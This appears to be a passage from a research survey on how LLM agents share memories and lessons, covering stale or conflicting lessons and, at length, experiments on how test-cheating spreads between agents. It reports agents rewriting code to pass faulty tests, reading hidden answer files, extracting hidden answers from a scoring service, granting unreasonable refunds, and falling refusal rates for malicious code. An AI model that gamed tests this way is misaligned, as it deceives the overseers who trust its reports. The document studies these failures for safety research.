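A mismatch between models is harder to notice because it produces no error message. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models distil lessons from their attempts at mathematics and programming problems, then gave those lessons to the same model or a different one. The table shows average accuracy across four benchmarks.

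| Reader | No lessons | Its own lessons | Unfiltered lessons from Qwen2.5-32B | Lessons from comparing its own attempts | MemCollab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 59.8% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.7% | 45.6% | 36.3% | 45.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.8% | 75.6% | – | 77.4% | 79.6% |

Both small models did worse with the larger model's unfiltered lessons than with no lessons at all. Qwen2.5-7B got only eight fewer answers right on 500 competition mathematics problems, which could be chance. Llama got 43 fewer right on those problems and 82 fewer on 500 school-level word problems. Using another model's lessons explains only part of Llama's decline, because it also got 49 fewer word problems right with its own lessons.

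This seems to conflict with GPT-4.1's nine-point gain from a stronger model's skills. A likely explanation is that those skills were partly about particular tools, which work the same way for every model. A lesson about solving mathematics problems describes a way of reasoning that a smaller model may not be able to carry out.

MemCollab tries to separate general lessons from one model's habits by comparing attempts at the same problem:

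1. Agents with different models attempt each training problem, and a program checks their answers.
2. The system takes the strongest model's attempt as the good example, unless that attempt failed and another model's succeeded.
3. A language model compares the good example with each of the other attempts and writes rules of the form "enforce this, avoid that". In one case, an agent had treated dependent events as independent, so the rule was to condition on earlier events and avoid assuming independence.
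4. The system labels each rule with the type of problem and the two models it compared.
5. When an agent starts a new problem, the system considers only rules for that type of problem that came from a comparison involving the agent's own model. It then retrieves the three most relevant matches.

For the coding agents, comparing the fifth agent's attempt with a colleague's might give the rule "build the packages that `billing` depends on before testing it, and avoid editing `billing` until the tests have run", which no longer names the compiler. But if the two agents had also used different compilers, a single comparison couldn't show which difference made the tests run, so the model might write a rule based on the wrong one. The method is also less reliable when every attempt fails, because it still treats the strongest model's attempt as the good example.

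All three models that read MemCollab's lessons got their best average scores with them. For the Qwen models, though, more of the gain came from comparing attempts than from including another model's. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.4 points by comparing pairs of its own attempts, and only 4.1 more when the comparisons included the larger model's. Llama gained 3.3 points from comparing its own attempts and 8.9 more from including the larger model's, which is the best evidence here that filtered lessons can transfer between models.

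### Lessons that have gone out of date

Suppose the maintainers move the code that `billing` needs from `core` into a new package, `ledger`. An agent that follows the old note builds `core` and gets the same missing-module error. It may then be more convinced that the bug is in `billing` than an agent without the note would be.

The agent could check the note against the repository, but agents often skip this step. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated memory, such as a user's former airline, even when the correct information is in front of them. Agents also ignore correct memories. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Telling agents to trust their notes less would probably make them ignore even more correct notes.

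One change can also make several notes wrong at once. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which new evidence overturns something an agent has stored about a user. Models often accepted questions that presupposed the old fact, and struggled to recognise that a change in one fact should invalidate related memories. In the repository, the move to `ledger` also breaks the fifth agent's build script and any skill that lists which packages to build. An agent that corrects the note may leave the script and skills unchanged.

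Rewriting lessons to correct them whenever new evidence arrives can introduce new errors. In a test reported in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents scored 43.2% when a model kept rewriting their lessons in place, 50.0% when the model could only add lessons, and 76.6% when the agents kept the raw trajectories instead. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so small mistakes build up, such as grouping cases that don't belong together or dropping a condition that mattered.

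### Lessons that contradict each other

Suppose the second agent works on a package whose tests take a minute, and learns to run all of them before submitting a fix. The fourth agent works on a package whose tests take three hours, and learns to run only the tests related to its change. Each lesson is right for the package where the agent learned it, but an agent that finds both in the store has to choose between them.

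Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveNet*, let agents keep both lessons by attaching conditions to them. Their system improves one harness for several clients, each with its own kind of work, such as a particular database or code library. A round goes as follows:

1. A server sends every client the same harness.
2. An agent at each client revises its copy to do better on that client's tasks.
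3. The server compares each revised copy with the common starting version, which isolates what the client changed. It also collects the logs and a list of the tasks that each copy newly solved or newly failed.
4. A language model sorts the changes. It adopts some for everyone, adopts others only for tasks from the client's own domain, and rejects those that merely encode the answer to one question.
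5. The model edits the adopted changes into a copy of the starting harness.
6. The server tests the result on tasks that the clients did not train on, and adopts it if it fixes at least as many tasks as it breaks. If it fails, the model gets one chance to revise it. If it fails again, everyone keeps the old harness.

The next round starts from whichever harness the server kept. In one merge, the model gave every agent a routine for retrying failed code, but limited a step that examines a data table's layout to tasks using the Pandas library. For the coding agents, the merged harness would run all the tests in the second agent's package and only the related tests in the fourth agent's.

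Nie and colleagues ran three rounds with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. For comparison, they ran a version that copied the best client's whole harness to every client after each round.

| Test | Tasks | Starting harness | Copying the best client | EvolveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (BIRD) | 150 | 57.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| Data-science code (DS-1000) | 200 | 55.5% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
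| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | 30 | 33.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 40 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Office workflows (ClawEval), mean score | 30 | 65.8% | 70.6% | 74.1% |

On data-science code, EvolveNet solved 33 tasks that the best client's harness failed and failed 15 that the harness solved, a gap too wide for chance in the test itself to explain. On database queries, the numbers were 9 and 7, which is no real difference.

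It is less clear that the conditions produced the gain. Starting from the same final client harnesses on the data-science tasks, a merge that had to apply every change to every client scored 66.5%, while EvolveNet scored 68.5%, a difference of only four tasks. The conditions seem to matter most where one client's needs are unusual. On tasks using Sklearn, the merge without conditions solved 11 of 24, EvolveNet solved 14, and the Sklearn client's own harness solved 15. Most of EvolveNet's advantage over copying the best client therefore seems to come from combining changes, as in the recombination experiments.

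The harness must also be able to observe the condition. EvolveNet's harness receives the domain of each task, so it can distinguish Pandas work from Sklearn work. If two agents disagree about why the tests in `billing` fail, no condition separates their lessons, so someone has to find out which one is right.

### Agents that change the same thing at once

Suppose the third agent renames the command that builds `core` while the fifth is writing a script that calls it by its old name. Each agent's tests pass on its own copy of the repository, but the script stops working once the maintainers merge both changes.

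Version-control software catches a clash when two agents edit the same lines, but it can miss this one. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* gives a similar example, in which one agent renames a field in an interface while another writes code that uses the old name. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to find such failures after a clean merge, and traces them to outdated information about what the other agent was doing.

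Keeping agents in separate files doesn't prevent all textual conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed merges for 715 pairs of pull requests, which are code changes an agent proposes for merging. In 47.3% of the textual conflicts, the agents had not worked on any of the same files.

Two agents working together can do worse than one working alone. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each built one feature in the same repository, and the features could conflict. Agents running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, around 50% less often than a single agent that built both features.

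In a study of larger teams, Anthropic researchers had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers measured the proportion of pull requests that the agents merged, and code sharing, which is how much of the content in the files an agent worked on came from others.

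The share of merged pull requests fell as the teams grew, most steeply with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most of them open. Their agents worked on the same files, ran into conflicts and abandoned the changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but only because their agents hardly touched one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial code sharing.

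A high merge rate can mean that agents have stopped building on one another's work, which prevents conflicts but also removes much of the opportunity to learn. A high merge rate also doesn't mean that the product is good, since all the games were bad. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

### How one wrong lesson becomes many

A wrong lesson can do more harm when an agent imitates it than when the agent treats it as one opinion among several. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents' use of stored examples tends to be closer to imitation. They tested three agents, which answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path and classified network attacks. Each agent stored finished tasks and retrieved similar ones as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more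 the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following.

Experience-following helps when the stored output is right. When it is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake, and if the store then keeps the new attempt, the next agent finds two bad examples. The damage therefore depends on what the store lets in:

| What the store adds | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
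|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every attempt to the store was worse than adding none, and clearly worse for two of the agents. To test whether errors in the store were the cause, Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones while retrieving the same examples. The gap between the agent and its error-free version widened over time when the store kept every attempt or only those that a language model approved, but it closed with the strict check.

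A single event can teach an agent a bad lesson. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began handing out refunds, which borders on reward hacking.

Lessons can also do harm in tasks very different from the ones where the agent learned them. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of bug fixing and then asked it to write malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before the bug fixing to 54.4% afterwards. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the rate to 66.9%. The same instruction reduced harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4% in 40 test cases with seven models. The researchers wrote the histories in those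 cases to make a bad choice look successful, so the last two percentages measure how easily memory misleads agents, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

A bad lesson may return after it is deleted. Suppose several agents have followed a stored rule that a missing-module error means a bug in `billing`. Even after someone deletes the rule, the store still holds trajectories in which agents respond to the error by editing `billing`. A model that distils lessons from these trajectories may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their evidence is a statistical association between earlier and later faulty rules, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

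The agents in these experiments mostly learned from their own past. A shared store probably makes the problem worse, because one agent's mistake reaches all the others, and each of them can add a new trajectory that seems to confirm it.

### How strict the check should be

The strictest check seemed to work best in the hospital and driving tests, but it compared each attempt with the known correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. Few working agents have such an answer or reviewer for every task, and strict checking by a less reliable judge can make an agent worse. Xiong and colleagues also deleted stored examples when the attempts that used them had gone badly. When they judged those attempts against the correct answers, the network agent improved from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model was the judge, the agent fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model's mistakes caused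 useful examples to be deleted.

Even an accurate test can discard good lessons if it covers too few tasks. EvolveNet accepts a merged harness that fixes as many test tasks as it breaks. When Nie and colleagues replayed their decisions with a rule that required a net improvement, the final score fell from 68.5% to 61.5% on data-science code and from 66.7% to 50.0% on programming contests. The second drop is only five tasks, and the replay did not repeat the later searches that the stricter rule would have changed. Still, a tie can hide a useful change. On the data-science tasks, the best client's harness beat EvolveNet's in the server's test, 69% to 63%, but lost to it in the final test, 59.5% to 68.5%.

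Combining lessons carefully also takes time. On the database queries, EvolveNet took 6,110 seconds. A single search over all the clients' tasks took 1,693 seconds, and a search with as many proposals as EvolveNet's clients made took 3,655. EvolveNet answered three more of the 150 questions correctly than the single search and five more than the larger search. Based on the reported speeds, EvolveNet spent about 70% of its time merging and testing. Almost all of that was merging, because the tests reused saved answers.

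Another approach is to postpone the judgement until an agent needs the lesson. Wang and colleagues' agents store only trajectories and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent either reads the most relevant trajectories directly or uses them to write guidance for itself, which it then discards. Across three benchmarks and three models, this method averaged 59.9% success, compared with 53.5% for agents that always read the trajectories directly and 49.0% for agents that stored distilled lessons. In four direct comparisons, storing the guidance instead of discarding it lowered success by 3.3 to 28.0 points. The method also used the fewest model calls per task, but this is only a rough guide to token use because calls differ in length. Discarding the guidance stops agents from reusing a faulty rule directly, but the trajectories that the rule influenced stay in the store.

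A store can also admit everything and learn which entries deserve trust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, give each entry a usefulness score *Q*, and update it whenever an agent has used the entry and received a reward *r*:

*Q* → *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

Here α sets how fast the score changes. If α is 0.2 and an entry with a score of 0.5 contributes to a failure (*r* = 0), its score falls to 0.4. When an agent needs help, the system shortlists similar entries and then ranks them by a mix of similarity and usefulness, so it stops using entries that look relevant but keep contributing to failures. On new tasks, this system beat the strongest competing memory system by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

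Such a score can fall when a note goes out of date, but only after the note has caused enough failures. It works less well when a lesson suits some agents and not others, because each entry has a single score for all agents. If the fifth agent's compiler is installed on half of the machines, the agent's build command will end up with a middling score, and the store may keep recommending it to agents that can't run it.

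## How a cheating shortcut spreads between agents

A cheat earns the reward for every agent that can carry it out, so a system that keeps whatever succeeds will keep the cheat too. There are no failures to serve as a warning, as there are when a lesson depends on one agent's compiler and fails for some of the agents that copy it.

### Two shortcuts with the same label

Many shortcuts are good. If the fifth coding agent finds a quick command that builds only `core`, the other agents should copy it. But suppose a test for `billing` wrongly expects an invoice total of 105 where the specification gives 100. An agent that writes its code to pass that test earns the reward, but its invoices are wrong.

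A shared record that marks each submission "accepted" or "rejected" can't distinguish these two cases, because the label depends only on whether the tests passed, and they passed both times. On the task with the faulty test, the label is misleading. Every correct solution fails that test, so any accepted submission breaks the specification and all the honest work is rejected. Copying the most successful peer is often a good rule, but here it leads an agent to copy a cheat.

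More informative labels can prevent a cheating shortcut from spreading. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, describe a public platform where agents work on open mathematical problems and can see one another's best solutions. One problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping. In April 2026, an agent posted an arrangement of 594 spheres, one more than the record, but some of them overlapped slightly. The platform scored arrangements by their amount of overlap, so everyone could see that this one was invalid and by how much. Other agents reduced the overlap to almost nothing and then found exact positions that removed it. Agents later raised the record to 604.

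Even there, according to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026), the platform's staff had to improve the checker overnight because the overlaps had become too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect. A checker that wasn't precise enough would have accepted an invalid arrangement, and other agents would have built on it.

### A task that honest work cannot pass

To measure cheating reliably, researchers need tasks that agents can't pass honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They told agents to follow the specification if the two conflict, so any pass is a cheat. On one set of repository tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time.

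Several precautions reduced cheating by agents working alone. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. On a set of short problems, strict instructions to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On repository tasks, letting it hand the problem to a human reduced the rate from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

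In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used problems from the same benchmark to test what happens when agents can see each other's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the sample sizes, analyses and predictions for each experiment in advance. The total counts an agent once for each round it works, and 9,167 of the 20,111 come from a single experiment with large networks.

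Each agent gets a programming problem with one wrong value in the visible tests, a private copy of the files and up to 20 tool calls. The instructions forbid tampering with the tests or tailoring code to them. An agent that can't complete the task as specified should write "ABORT" and explain why. Strict instructions and an option to abort also worked very well against cheating when GPT-5 worked alone. An honest agent submits correct code that fails one test, or reports the faulty test.

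Agents in teams can also open a file with the code each teammate submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, a program marks each entry as accepted if the code passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not.

### Where the first cheat comes from

Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% (133 of 408) cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy.

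Vaid found that one sentence in the instructions for teams was responsible. It told agents that a submission counts as accepted once it passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it. The sentence was true, and the rule against cheating was still next to it, but an agent could easily take it to mean that nobody would look beyond the tests.

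The 133 agents cheated independently. This is easy to mistake for a shortcut spreading from agent to agent because, as Anthropic warns, copies of one model tend to make the same bad decisions.

### Copying a cheat that passed

Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of copying. Some problems may lead to more cheating than others, and teams that cheated in the first round were more likely to be working on those problems.

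A later experiment avoids this problem because Vaid decided how many accepted cheats each agent would see.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Most of the increase in cheating came from seeing a single accepted cheat. Luna's increase should be measured from 44%, not from the 7% for agents working alone, because the sentence about acceptance had already raised its rate. The result for GPT-4.1 is more striking because it rarely cheated until it saw another agent do it. Vaid pooled ten comparisons with 1,779 agents and estimates that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 119, with a 95% range of 72 to 197. That would raise a 10% cheating rate to about 93%.

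All five OpenAI models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and so did two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had clearly noticed the problem and wasn't just failing to copy the cheat.

Claude models do not always resist copying. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in up to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. The two studies used different models, cheats and instructions.

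### Permission or method

There are two main explanations for why agents copy an accepted cheat. They may take its acceptance as a sign that the team tolerates cheating despite the rule. Or they may copy it because it shows them code that passes when every correct solution fails. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because correcting the label removes the sign of permission but leaves the code visible.

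Combining several of Vaid's experiments gives a rough test of the two. All the figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| | No cheat in the record | A teammate's cheat in the record |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, and no sentence about acceptance | 6% (4 of 68) | 64% (54 of 84) |
| Sentence about acceptance, and any cheat marked accepted | 44% (30 of 68) | 96% (81 of 84) |

Permission without a method to copy raised the cheating rate from 6% to 44%. A cheat that nobody had approved raised it from 6% to 64%. Both permission and a method to copy therefore seem to increase cheating, and the cheat alone had at least as large an effect as approval alone. These comparisons are approximate because the figures come from three different experiments. The 64% also isn't purely an effect of method, since an unapproved cheat still shows that a teammate was willing to break the rule.

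When Vaid removed only the labels from the accepted record, 74 of 84 agents still cheated. When Vaid removed only the sentence, 68 of 84 did. Either one alone was nearly enough. That makes sense because an agent that knows passing code is accepted can run the tests on a teammate's code and work out the label.

#### Marking the cheat as rejected

The odds that an agent copied a cheat were about 22 times higher when the record marked it accepted than when the record marked the same cheat rejected, left it unlabelled or reported that the acceptance had been withdrawn. But most agents copied even a cheat marked rejected. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater was penalised reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

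Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with the judgement of an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. This rate of 34% was about five times the rate for agents working alone.

The method explanation accounts for this well. An agent that sees a rejected cheat can still run the code, watch the visible tests pass and conclude that the approach works. Rejecting a cheat but leaving its code in the record therefore only partly prevents the cheat from spreading. Deleting the code as well might stop it completely, but Vaid leaves that test to future work.

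#### Other signs of permission

Agents shown an accepted cheat often said they copied it because it had been accepted. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Models' written reasoning can leave out what drove their behaviour, so Vaid relies more on the label experiments.

Vaid also trained a probe, a simple measurement of a model's internal activity, to detect statements in Llama-3.1-8B that cheating on the tests was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating is allowed), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The higher score for accepted cheats fits the permission explanation, but the margins of error overlap, and Llama is a small model that answered in a single reply without tools.

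There is better evidence that permission alone can spread rule-breaking when agents don't need to learn a method. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for a company. A new environmental regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, but they cost almost twice as much as the others. Any assistant could break the rule by naming a cheaper supplier, so news about other firms could change only what seemed normal or risky.

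In this test, agents responded more clearly to news that another company had been fined than to news that another agent had escaped an audit. When the regulation was weakly enforced, Grok 4.1 Fast followed it 8% of the time, but 92% of the time after learning of the fine. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 12% to 80%. News of the escaped audit made models less compliant, but the drop was statistically significant for only two of the twelve models.

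Besides permission and method, another possible explanation is that agents take an acceptance as evidence that the test is right and the specification wrong. If so, telling them that the test is faulty should reduce copying. In Vaid's experiment, adding a note that the accepted code exploited a faulty test roughly halved copying by GPT-4.1 (86% without the note, 44% with it) and by GPT-5.6 Terra (61% without, 32% with), but Luna still copied 81% of the time, down from 95%. Some agents may therefore have been misled, but most Luna agents copied the cheat even with the note. Telling GPT-4.1 that the record was for information only reduced its copying slightly, from 86% to 80%.

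### Warnings from honest agents

Honest agents can try to stop the copying by warning their teammates. Vaid had one honest agent post a team chat warning that named the faulty test and the rule. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated without a warning and 18 of 84 cheated after one. A message from the cheater recommending its approach made no difference, with 53 of 84 cheating.

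Repeating the warning reduced cheating further. When agents saw an unlabelled record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Warnings were much less effective when the record marked the cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. An honest agent's note in the record explaining why it had aborted the task had almost no effect. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without it.

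Warnings therefore need to arrive before a submission is accepted, which is difficult when a program accepts code as soon as the tests pass. Vaid suggests accepting a submission only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. Zhong's results for agents working alone support the first suggestion, but Vaid did not test it in a team. The audit line is similar to the second suggestion, and about two-thirds of the agents still copied when it was used.

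### Whether the habit lasts

To test whether agents copy a cheat only once and then return to honest work, Vaid gave them a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty.

These agents still had the whole first problem in their conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, a seven-point gap could easily be chance. That is mildly reassuring for stores of short written lessons. But a store of raw trajectories gives an agent something much closer to the full conversation, and nobody has tested whether agents pick up the habit from it too.

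The 70% might not be a social effect. Most agents that saw the accepted cheat presumably copied it, so by the second problem they also had their own record of cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* describes how strongly an agent's own record can affect its behavior. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had single agents play ten consecutive games of Wordle, in which players guess a hidden word. The agents kept their memory between games and could access a set of files, one of which contained the answer.

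Five models each played 20 runs. Three of them (GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read the answer, often only after several games. Once a model had read it, it almost always did so again. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never read it.

Roth and colleagues argue that such repetition is hard to explain as an accident. They concede that an agent might open the file out of curiosity the first time, but find this much less believable the fifth time. Still, repetition doesn't mean that cheating once changes an agent's attitude to the rules. After the first time, the agent knows where the answer is, so cheating again takes very little effort. This is the same as the method explanation, except that the agent gets the method from its own memory instead of a teammate's code.

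Agents don't seem to trust their own earlier work more than a teammate's. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when Vaid presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when Vaid presented it as their own earlier attempt.

### Networks of 256 agents

In a large organisation, an agent sees the work of only a few others, so a cheat can spread only if each agent that copies it exposes new agents to it. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test this. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. In some networks, an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, while in others the links were random.

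On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating at the end.

The planted cheaters can't have caused most of the early cheating. Judging by the reported numbers of agents, the 11% is an average over four networks with 764 unplanted agents in total, or about 84 cheaters. The four planted cheaters had only 24 neighbours between them. Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and ran another experiment to explain it. Agents that saw six honest teammates' code fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time. Agents with an empty record almost never cheated, whether their team had 7 members or 256.

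So failure can encourage cheating too. An agent that sees six correct solutions rejected learns that honest work won't pass. Roth and colleagues found something similar with agents playing alone. Most models cheated more often as the games became harder. Once some agents have cheated, copying can become the main cause of further cheating, and it probably accounts for a good deal of the rise from 11% to 30%.

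Cheating reached 34% in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones. Random links carry information to distant parts of a network faster, so one would expect more cheating in the random networks, but by the same count there were only two silent networks of each kind. The choice of problem mattered far more. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though the design again included a planted cheater. Vaid's main text doesn't explain why. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from one programming problem.

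### Cheating that nobody planted

Vaid's experiments used only a narrow kind of task, which limits all of the results. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so honest work could never be accepted, whereas most real tests can be passed honestly. In most experiments the first cheat was also planted, with the main exception being the second, where teams produced their own cheats. The experiments therefore show how agents respond to an accepted cheat, but not how often one would appear and spread in ordinary work.

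Cheats do arise unprompted in less artificial settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker model. The agents shared findings on a forum and code in common storage, and a remote service scored their results. After a combined 800 hours, they had closed 97% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers had closed 23% in a week of tuning existing methods.

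The agents also cheated by exploiting patterns in the data that revealed the answers, keeping the luckiest of many training runs, and extracting some of the hidden answers from the scoring service. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. An agent could have picked up a cheat from the forum or the shared code, but Wen and colleagues don't report whether any did. Since all nine agents ran the same model, several could have found the same cheat independently.

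*A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) is a closer match to Vaid's experiments. Cheating arose without the researchers inducing it, and some agents reported it to the group. According to Vaid, those agents had no tools to stop it from spreading. Vaid thinks the timing may also have mattered, since warnings largely failed once a cheat had been accepted. A whistleblower that could withdraw an acceptance or remove the code from the record would need to act only once, instead of having to persuade every other agent through messages.

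## When a copied cheat grows and when it dies out

In Vaid's networks, cheating nearly tripled over three rounds on one problem and never appeared on the other. Hu and colleagues derive a number for predicting whether a rare cheat will spread or disappear as agents copy one another. It works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease, the average number of people each patient infects.

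### The propagation factor

In the model, agents work in rounds. Before each attempt, an agent sees *k* submissions drawn at random from those the tests accepted in the previous round. A share *x* of the accepted submissions are cheats. An agent that sees exactly one cheat submits a cheat with probability θ. An agent that sees only honest submissions passes the tests without cheating with probability *u*.

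Suppose 2% of accepted submissions are cheats, each agent sees *k* = 5 accepted submissions, and an agent that sees a cheat copies it with probability θ = 0.1. In 1,000 attempts, about 100 agents see a cheat and about ten copy it. If the tasks are easy and 800 honest submissions also pass, the cheats' share of accepted submissions falls from 2% to 1.2%. If the tasks are hard and only 300 honest submissions pass, the share rises to 3.2%.

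In general, about *kx* of the attempts see a cheat, *kx*θ produce a new one, and *u* pass honestly. The new share is therefore roughly *kx*θ divided by *u*, which is the old share multiplied by the propagation factor:

*R* = *k*θ / *u*

A rare cheat becomes more common if *R* is above 1 and less common if *R* is below 1. In the example, *R* is about 0.6 on the easy tasks and 1.7 on the hard ones.

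| Share of cheats | Easy tasks (*u* = 0.8) | Hard tasks (*u* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| After one round | 1.25% | 3.3% |
| After two rounds | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| After three rounds | 0.5% | 9.3% |

The formula is accurate only while cheats are rare. As they become common, many agents see several at once, and the cheats add to the accepted total. If seeing several cheats is no more persuasive than seeing one, their share on the hard tasks is closer to 7% after three rounds and levels off at about 17%. So a cheat with a factor above 1 will become established but may never become dominant.

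Sharing is therefore riskiest on hard tasks, where few honest solutions dilute the cheats. An agent also has the most to gain from a peer's solution on these tasks. Liu and colleagues' language models, for example, borrowed a peer's answer only after all their own attempts had failed. This worked well with a reliable checker, but with a flawed one it would limit borrowing to the tasks where cheats are hardest to dilute. In Vaid's experiments, where no honest solution could pass, *u* was zero.

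A stronger model should help by solving more tasks honestly, which raises *u*. But it may also be better at recognising and reproducing a cheat, which raises θ. Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating among more capable models in their tests with impossible tasks.

### Which models copied

To test how cheats spread, Hu and colleagues first needed agents that cheat without being told to. They gave open models synthetic documents about how test programs work and can be fooled, then trained them with reinforcement learning on programming problems, using a flawed test program to determine the reward. The models learned to add code that makes the tests report success whether or not the solution works. The cheats came from two of these models, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B.

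The researchers then paired each source with ordinary models on 163 new problems. They counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check of its answers. They inspected 400 submissions with this label by hand, and all were cheats.

They tested four ways for a cheat to reach another agent:

- In direct copying, the agent saw three, five or ten accepted submissions from the source. These solved other problems, so the agent could copy the trick but not an answer.
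- In the feedback test, an agent whose first attempt failed also saw the test output and could revise its code over several rounds.
- With a shared memory, the source and the other agent solved the same 12 problems in turn, and both could later read all earlier submissions and results.
- In the planning test, the source wrote a plan in ordinary language and the other agent wrote the code. After each failure, both could revise their work.

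The table gives the results for the Qwen-based source, with ten examples in the first two tests.

| Model | Direct copying | After a failed first attempt | Shared memory | Following a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
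| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
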